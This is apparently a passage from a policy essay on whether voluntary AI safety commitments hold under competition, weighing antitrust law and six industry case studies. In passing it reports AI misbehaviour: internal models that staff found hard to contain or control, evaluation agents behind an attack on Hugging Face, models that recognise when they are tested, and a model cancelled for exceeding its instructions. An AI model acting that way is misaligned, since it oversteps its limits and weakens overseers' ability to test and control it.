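Two labs that would prefer to test their models but fear losing the market could in principle agree to test them. US antitrust law makes this risky because it generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even because it expects others to follow, but it may not arrange this with them.

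Safety is not an automatic defence for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. AI companies could distinguish their case by agreeing only on tests or security standards, which restrict competition less than an agreement to delay products, but they can't be sure how a court would rule.

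Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

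Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the companies kept releasing competing models. The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers may now advise executives to say less. An executive who publicly offers to slow down if others do is trying to build the trust that Askell and colleagues thought cooperation needs.

A full exemption has risks too, because companies could use safety talks to fix prices or keep out smaller rivals. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about one for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance on which discussions are lawful would help companies share test methods and information about dangerous abilities. It would help less with agreements to delay a release, the kind of promise a competitive shock strains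 most.

### Models that staff don't want to release

On November 24, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

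Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did this would follow every release norm, since it would have no public release to stage, document or test. But it could still gain on its rivals by using the model to write code and speed up its research, so withholding the model would be a way to compete as well as a precaution.

Keeping a model internal would also leave the public knowing less. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send California officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but does not require them to publish those summaries. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because the agents responsible were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

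## Voluntary rules under competition in other industries

Other industries had rules of restraint long before AI developers did, and some of those industries later faced new competition. Six cases are especially useful because researchers or investigators could date the competition, measure it, or compare companies that followed a rule with companies that didn't.

| Case | Rule | Competition | Result |
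|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor advertising in the US | No advertisements on radio or television | Decades of losing customers to beer and wine | The trade body dropped the ban in November 1996, about eight months after Seagram first broke it |
| Credit ratings | Rate borrowers accurately | A third large agency grew from 1997 to 2007 | Ratings became higher and less informative, though a later study disputes the rise |
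| Car emissions tests in New York | Fail cars with faulty emissions controls | More test stations nearby | Stations passed more cars |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Prove to a regulator that the aircraft is safe | A more efficient Airbus | Two crashes that killed 346 people |
| Responsible Care in the chemical industry | Follow shared codes on pollution and safety | No sudden change | Members improved no faster than other companies |
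| Nuclear power in the US | Accept inspections by other operators | Electricity markets opened in the 1990s | Safety did not get worse |

These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often voluntary rules fail. The law already governed two of them, car tests and aircraft, but they still show how strictly people apply a rule when competitors are close. This matters for AI because a developer can run every test it promised and still run them badly.

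### The distillers' advertising ban

In 1936, American distillers agreed not to advertise on radio, and in 1948 they extended this voluntary ban to television. Thomas Hemphill, in the magazine Regulation (1998), describes the ban as a concession to people angry about the end of Prohibition. Brewers and wine makers faced less hostility and made no such promise.

The distillers were therefore following a rule that their closest competitors did not. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits' share of the American alcohol market fell from 44 to 29 percent, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 percent. Analysts also blamed healthier lifestyles and concern about drink-driving laws, so advertising explained at most part of the decline, but distillers could change how they advertised.

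In autumn 1995, executives at Seagram, a major distiller, wrote a 27-page memo on how to abandon the spirits industry's voluntary ban on television advertising. They had evidence that television had increased sales of other products, from cameras to nicotine patches. They decided to start on cable and local stations without announcing the change. Seagram aired a whiskey commercial on cable in March 1996 and on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). Other distillers began to follow. On November 7, the board of the trade body, which represented about 90 percent of the spirits sold in the country, voted unanimously to drop the ban. The industry said it wanted the same freedom to advertise as brewers and wine makers, according to the Roanoke Times' *Liquor Makers Repeal Ad Ban* (1996).

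The AI cases rarely include evidence as good as Seagram's memo, which predates the company's decision and gives sales as the reason. Besides competition, a US Supreme Court ruling probably made it less risky for the rest of the industry to drop the voluntary ban. In May 1996, the Court struck down a Rhode Island law against advertising liquor prices, which would have made it harder for Congress to replace the voluntary ban with a legal one. But the ruling came months after the memo, so it can't explain why Seagram made its plan.

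There was also no sudden shock from outside. The ban survived more than fifteen years of falling sales, then collapsed within five months of Seagram's first commercial on a network affiliate. It had also survived an earlier breach by another distiller, Allied Domecq, which had advertised a brandy on Spanish-language channels for five years, according to a June 1996 report in the Roanoke Times. A rule may survive when one company ignores it in a small part of the market, but not when a company breaks it openly and rivals expect to lose sales as a result.

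The broadcasters held out longer than the distillers. ABC, CBS and Fox refused liquor commercials, and NBC advised its stations to do the same. Two days after the vote, President Clinton told the distillers to "get back on the ban" in *The President's Radio Address*. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that Seagram still reached 51 television markets and 119 radio markets within two years, largely through local stations and cable. No national network agreed to run liquor commercials until December 2001, when NBC made a deal with the drinks company Diageo. NBC dropped the plan the following March after committees in both houses of Congress asked it to reconsider, according to *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

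The networks had a commercial reason to refuse liquor ads. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, and broadcasters feared that a dispute over liquor would lead Congress to restrict all alcohol advertising. Cloud companies and app stores could act as similar gatekeepers for AI, but they have much less control over open-weight models.

Like the distillers, AI developers have some competitors that never made the promise. DeepSeek, for instance, was not among the sixteen companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024. A company that keeps its promise may then lose customers to one that has not broken any promise.

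### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating agency rates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. Investors want accurate ratings, while borrowers want high ones, which make borrowing cheaper. During the period studied, the agencies had to rely largely on their own standards and concern for their reputations to resist pressure from borrowers.

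For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded through a series of mergers. In the median industry, its share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. A larger rise in ratings where Fitch grew most would suggest that competition was a cause, whereas a rise across all industries could have many causes.

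Becker and Milbourn found that when Fitch's share of an industry was about 14 percentage points higher, S&P's ratings were higher by an average of one step for every five companies. The estimate fell to one step for every nine companies when they compared each company with itself over time. The effect was stronger for companies with a lot of debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

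Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that rates strictly may displease a customer now but gains business later because investors trust it. If a new rival will take some of that later business, the agency has less reason to be strict. The same reasoning applies to the repeated version of the payoff example in the first section, where a lab keeps testing only if later rounds are worth enough to it.

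Competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found that ratings of insurance companies were better after a second agency entered that market, and that competition among analysts who forecast company results had benefits. Those analysts make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was right, whereas a bond may take ten or twenty years to mature. The analysts also aren't paid by the companies they analyse.

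The finding about higher ratings is also disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. On government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The evidence from credit ratings is suggestive, but garages provide a clearer test of the same idea.

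### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to carry them out. The state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less. But it can attract them by passing cars that should fail, which is illegal but difficult to detect. A loyal customer may bring the garage thousands of dollars' worth of repairs.

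*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by around 0.1 percentage points. Because 93 percent of cars passed anyway, this meant that, even at the low end of the estimates, an extra competitor led stations to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

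Areas with many testing stations might simply have better-maintained cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for groups that competition should not affect. Some stations test only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a police department or a university, and have no customers to lose. These stations were no more lenient when there were other stations nearby. Competition also made no detectable difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

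The effect of competition also depended on how easily a mechanic could cheat. For cars built from 2001 onwards, the state allowed fewer incomplete readings from the car's computer, which made one common trick harder. Competition had almost no effect on the results for these cars, but it had a clear effect for cars built from 1996 to 2000, which were subject to a looser rule.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but their figures support this only for crowded areas. A new station with no competitor nearby had a pass rate almost 1 percentage point lower than an established one's. New stations became more lenient with each additional competitor, at about four times the rate of established stations, but by this estimate they were more lenient than established stations only once they had about five competitors nearby.

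Competition also explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies cited by Bennett and colleagues estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail. Most drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage has some reason to please them even when it has no nearby competitor.

A stricter standard may not help if the tester can still adjust the result. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* reports that when one state tightened its vehicle emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Making a test harder to manipulate, as New York did for newer cars, seems more promising than tightening the limits. AI companies that promise more tests or lower risk thresholds face the same problem if they can still choose how thoroughly to test.

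### The 737 MAX and the limits of regulation

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular aircraft. Boeing responded the next year by putting new engines on the 737, which it had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the result, the 737 MAX, in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia less than five months later.

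Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. On the Indonesian flight, a faulty reading triggered the software more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the plane in the air.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), attributes the aircraft's crashes to faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the five main factors and connects it to Boeing's need to compete with the A320neo. According to ASIS International, an association of security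 professionals, investigators found several instances in which Boeing's efforts to cut costs and avoid slowing production put passengers in danger.

Unlike a voluntary norm, certification had the force of law. But the FAA had delegated part of the work to Boeing employees, who had a conflict of interest. Boeing also withheld crucial information from pilots, including the existence of MCAS. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane had complied with the regulations. The investigators replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the regulations were flawed. A similar objection applies to OpenAI's defence of its GPT-4o tests and Google's defence of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since a company can keep a loosely worded promise without doing what people expected.

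The evidence that competition caused the crashes is weaker than the evidence about garages. Boeing can't be compared with a company that designed the same plane without a competitor, and engineers can make bad assumptions about pilots even when they have plenty of time. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", as Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes. The case is better evidence that a regulator may fail to stop a company under commercial pressure, especially if the company does much of the checking.

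The 737 MAX also shows how late the damage can appear. Almost eight years passed between the launch of the A320neo and the first MAX crash, and by then the MAX was Boeing's best-selling jet. In early 2018, the MAX would have looked like a successful response to competition. So an AI company that hurries a release and has no accident in the following months has learned fairly little about whether hurrying was safe.

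Aviation also provides one of the main arguments that a race to the bottom is not inevitable. In 2020, Will Hunt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how the industry was adopting AI. He found that companies had been slow and cautious about using it in safety-critical systems, despite strong commercial rivalry. Strict regulation and a long-established concern for safety were part of the reason.

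Hunt's conclusion can be reconciled with the MAX crashes. An unfamiliar technology such as machine learning doesn't fit the FAA's established methods of approval, so a company that wants to use it has to do a lot of extra work. The MAX, however, went through as an amendment to the approval of an older plane. Aviation's safeguards worked well for technology that was obviously new, but less well for a plane that its maker presented as a small change. AI developers' norms have a similar weakness. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.1 without system cards.

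### Responsible Care, a weak rule without a shock

A voluntary rule can fail even without sudden pressure from a competitor. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, only 14 percent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

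The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which its roughly 180 members had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. But it didn't require companies to cut pollution by a set amount. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

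King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's self-regulation program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions data that American factories must report publicly, weighted by toxicity. The whole industry cut its emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress. But members did not improve faster than non-members, and by some measures they improved more slowly.

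The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that such companies had the most to gain from looking responsible. If every member displays the same badge and outsiders can't see what each one does, a company can benefit from the badge's reputation without doing the work. Non-members began reducing their pollution faster after 1989, possibly because the programme drew attention to companies outside it.

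Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, they no longer found that members improved more slowly, but they still found no sign of a benefit.

King describes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* how the industry then changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside checks and created a system for disciplining members. His later research with colleagues seems to show a positive effect, with members becoming more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

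The AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 share several of the original programme's weaknesses. Companies set their own risk thresholds, report on themselves and face no expulsion. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required all factories to publish the same figures, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had made the White House commitments. AI has no comparable public record of how long each developer tests its models or how often its systems cause harm.

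### Nuclear inspections that held

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees described the system in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could shut all of them down.

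According to King and Lenox, Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They say it differed from Responsible Care in having fewer members, government regulation that limited economic competition between them, and the backing of a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, and in one of those cases the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

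This early success is less relevant to AI because nuclear operators faced limited competition. In the 1980s, most nuclear plants belonged to local monopolies whose state-regulated prices let them recover their costs, so a careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one. In the payoff example, this corresponds to a very small gain in market share and a large penalty, so even selfish companies would keep testing.

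A better test came when many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s. Over the following years, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that depended on market prices for their revenue. Some people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In 2014, the economist Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. She found that safety had not deteriorated and had improved on some measures.

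A plausible reason is that safety problems often force a reactor to stop, and an owner who sells at market prices loses money every day it stands idle, so competition gives the owner a financial reason to be careful. But Hausman could measure only fairly common events, such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation. The risk of a very rare disaster might rise without showing up in her data. Her result also reflects both the commission's regulations and the industry's own inspections, so it doesn't prove that the inspections would have held up without the regulations.

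Nuclear operators also competed differently from AI developers. Electricity is the same whichever plant produces it, and no operator wins the market by starting its reactor a month early.

### Shared harm and outside inspection

Four features help to explain why some of these rules held and others did not. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Case | Does one company's failure hurt its rivals? | Do outsiders inspect? | Can anyone punish a breach? | Do buyers prefer leniency? |
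|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquor advertising | Somewhat | No need, since anyone can see an advertisement | No | Not directly |
| Credit ratings | Somewhat | Very little | Mainly through lost reputation | Borrowers do, investors don't |
| Emissions tests | Hardly | Occasional audits | Yes, but detection is difficult | Yes |
| 737 MAX | Somewhat | Yes, but partly through Boeing's own staff | Yes | Airlines wanted less pilot training, not unsafe planes |
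| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | No | Not in practice | Mostly indifferent |
| Nuclear power | Very much | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI developers in 2026 | After a disaster, probably | Some, usually by invitation | To a limited extent | It depends on the safeguard |

Nuclear power is the only case with all four features in its favour, so comparing industries can't show which feature matters most. Comparisons within each industry are more informative.

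When one company's failure harms the whole industry, companies have a reason to create a voluntary rule, but much less reason to obey it when nobody is watching. Chemical companies shared a reputation as thoroughly as nuclear operators did, yet their voluntary program, Responsible Care, achieved little at first. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when the harm is shared, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

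An AI developer's failure harms its competitors less than a nuclear operator's accident harms other operators, at least when the failure is an ordinary one. When Google's Bard made a mistake in its first advertisement, Google's share price fell, and Microsoft had a rival chatbot ready for users. A much worse accident would probably lead to new laws for every developer. Developers may therefore have a stronger shared interest in preventing disasters than in fixing everyday flaws, but a company can also most easily persuade itself that its own small shortcut won't matter when the risk is a disaster.

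The evidence for outside inspection is better, because Responsible Care seems to have improved after the industry introduced inspection along with discipline. AI developers let outsiders test their models, but they usually choose the testers and decide what the testers can see and when. This puts the testers in a position similar to that of a rating agency or a garage, which can lose business by being strict. Many AI testers are non-profits or government institutes and have less to gain from pleasing a developer, but they may still fear losing access, as Bommasani and colleagues warned.

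AI developers would find it hard to copy the nuclear industry's peer inspections. Nuclear operators could let engineers from neighbouring utilities into their plants because the utilities weren't competing for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones that were already public. They have much more to lose by showing a rival an unreleased model, and antitrust law makes them more cautious. Nuclear inspectors also know roughly what a well-run plant looks like, whereas AI testers are still working out what to measure. Some AI models can now recognise when they are being tested, whereas in a nuclear plant only the workers can.

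### Enforcement and what buyers want

When a regulator backs a voluntary rule, companies have a reason to take inspections seriously. INPO had little need to punish anyone itself, because it could give its findings to a commission that could close a plant. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies and don't compete with them. The study of government debt ratings is consistent with this, since regulatory pressure weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings.

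California's Senate Bill 53 has begun to move AI in that direction by letting the state enforce the safety frameworks that large developers publish. But each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, while INPO judged all its members by common standards. The law's maximum fine per violation is also only one-hundredth of the value of the free use that Anthropic offered its Project Glasswing partners. The European Union's fines are a more serious threat because they can rise with a company's turnover.

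The 737 MAX case shows the risk of relying on a regulator that lacks independent information. Officials who depend on an AI developer for test results, technical explanations and access to the model may struggle to disagree with that developer. Insurance could help, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. Nuclear operators insure one another through a mutual company, which gives each a financial interest in the others' safety. AI developers have no established equivalent, and insurers have little accident data for pricing a rare catastrophe.

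Buyers' preferences may be the best predictor of which safeguards competition will weaken. Competition didn't affect the emissions-testing stations that served only one organisation's vehicles. They had the same equipment and rules as other garages, but no customers who could go elsewhere. At the other garages, drivers wanted their vehicles to pass, and the people who breathed the fumes had no say.

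Some AI safeguards are in a similar position. A filter that blocks help with hacking or sexual images of real people protects third parties and only annoys the user it refuses. Competition pushes developers to loosen such filters, as when OpenAI relaxed its image rules while rivals were more permissive. A waitlist is even less popular, since it turns away everyone. But customers want a model that doesn't delete the wrong files or hide what it has done, so testing for those faults may win a developer business. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its instructions, a decision that served its customers as well as the public.

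Even this kind of competition works only if buyers can recognise the safer product. Airlines bought the 737 MAX and passengers boarded it because they didn't know about its flaw. Forecasters are under more pressure to be accurate because their mistakes become obvious within months. AI customers will quickly notice if a model is unreliable at everyday work, but they can't easily tell whether its developer spent six months or one week looking for dangers that may never appear in their own use.
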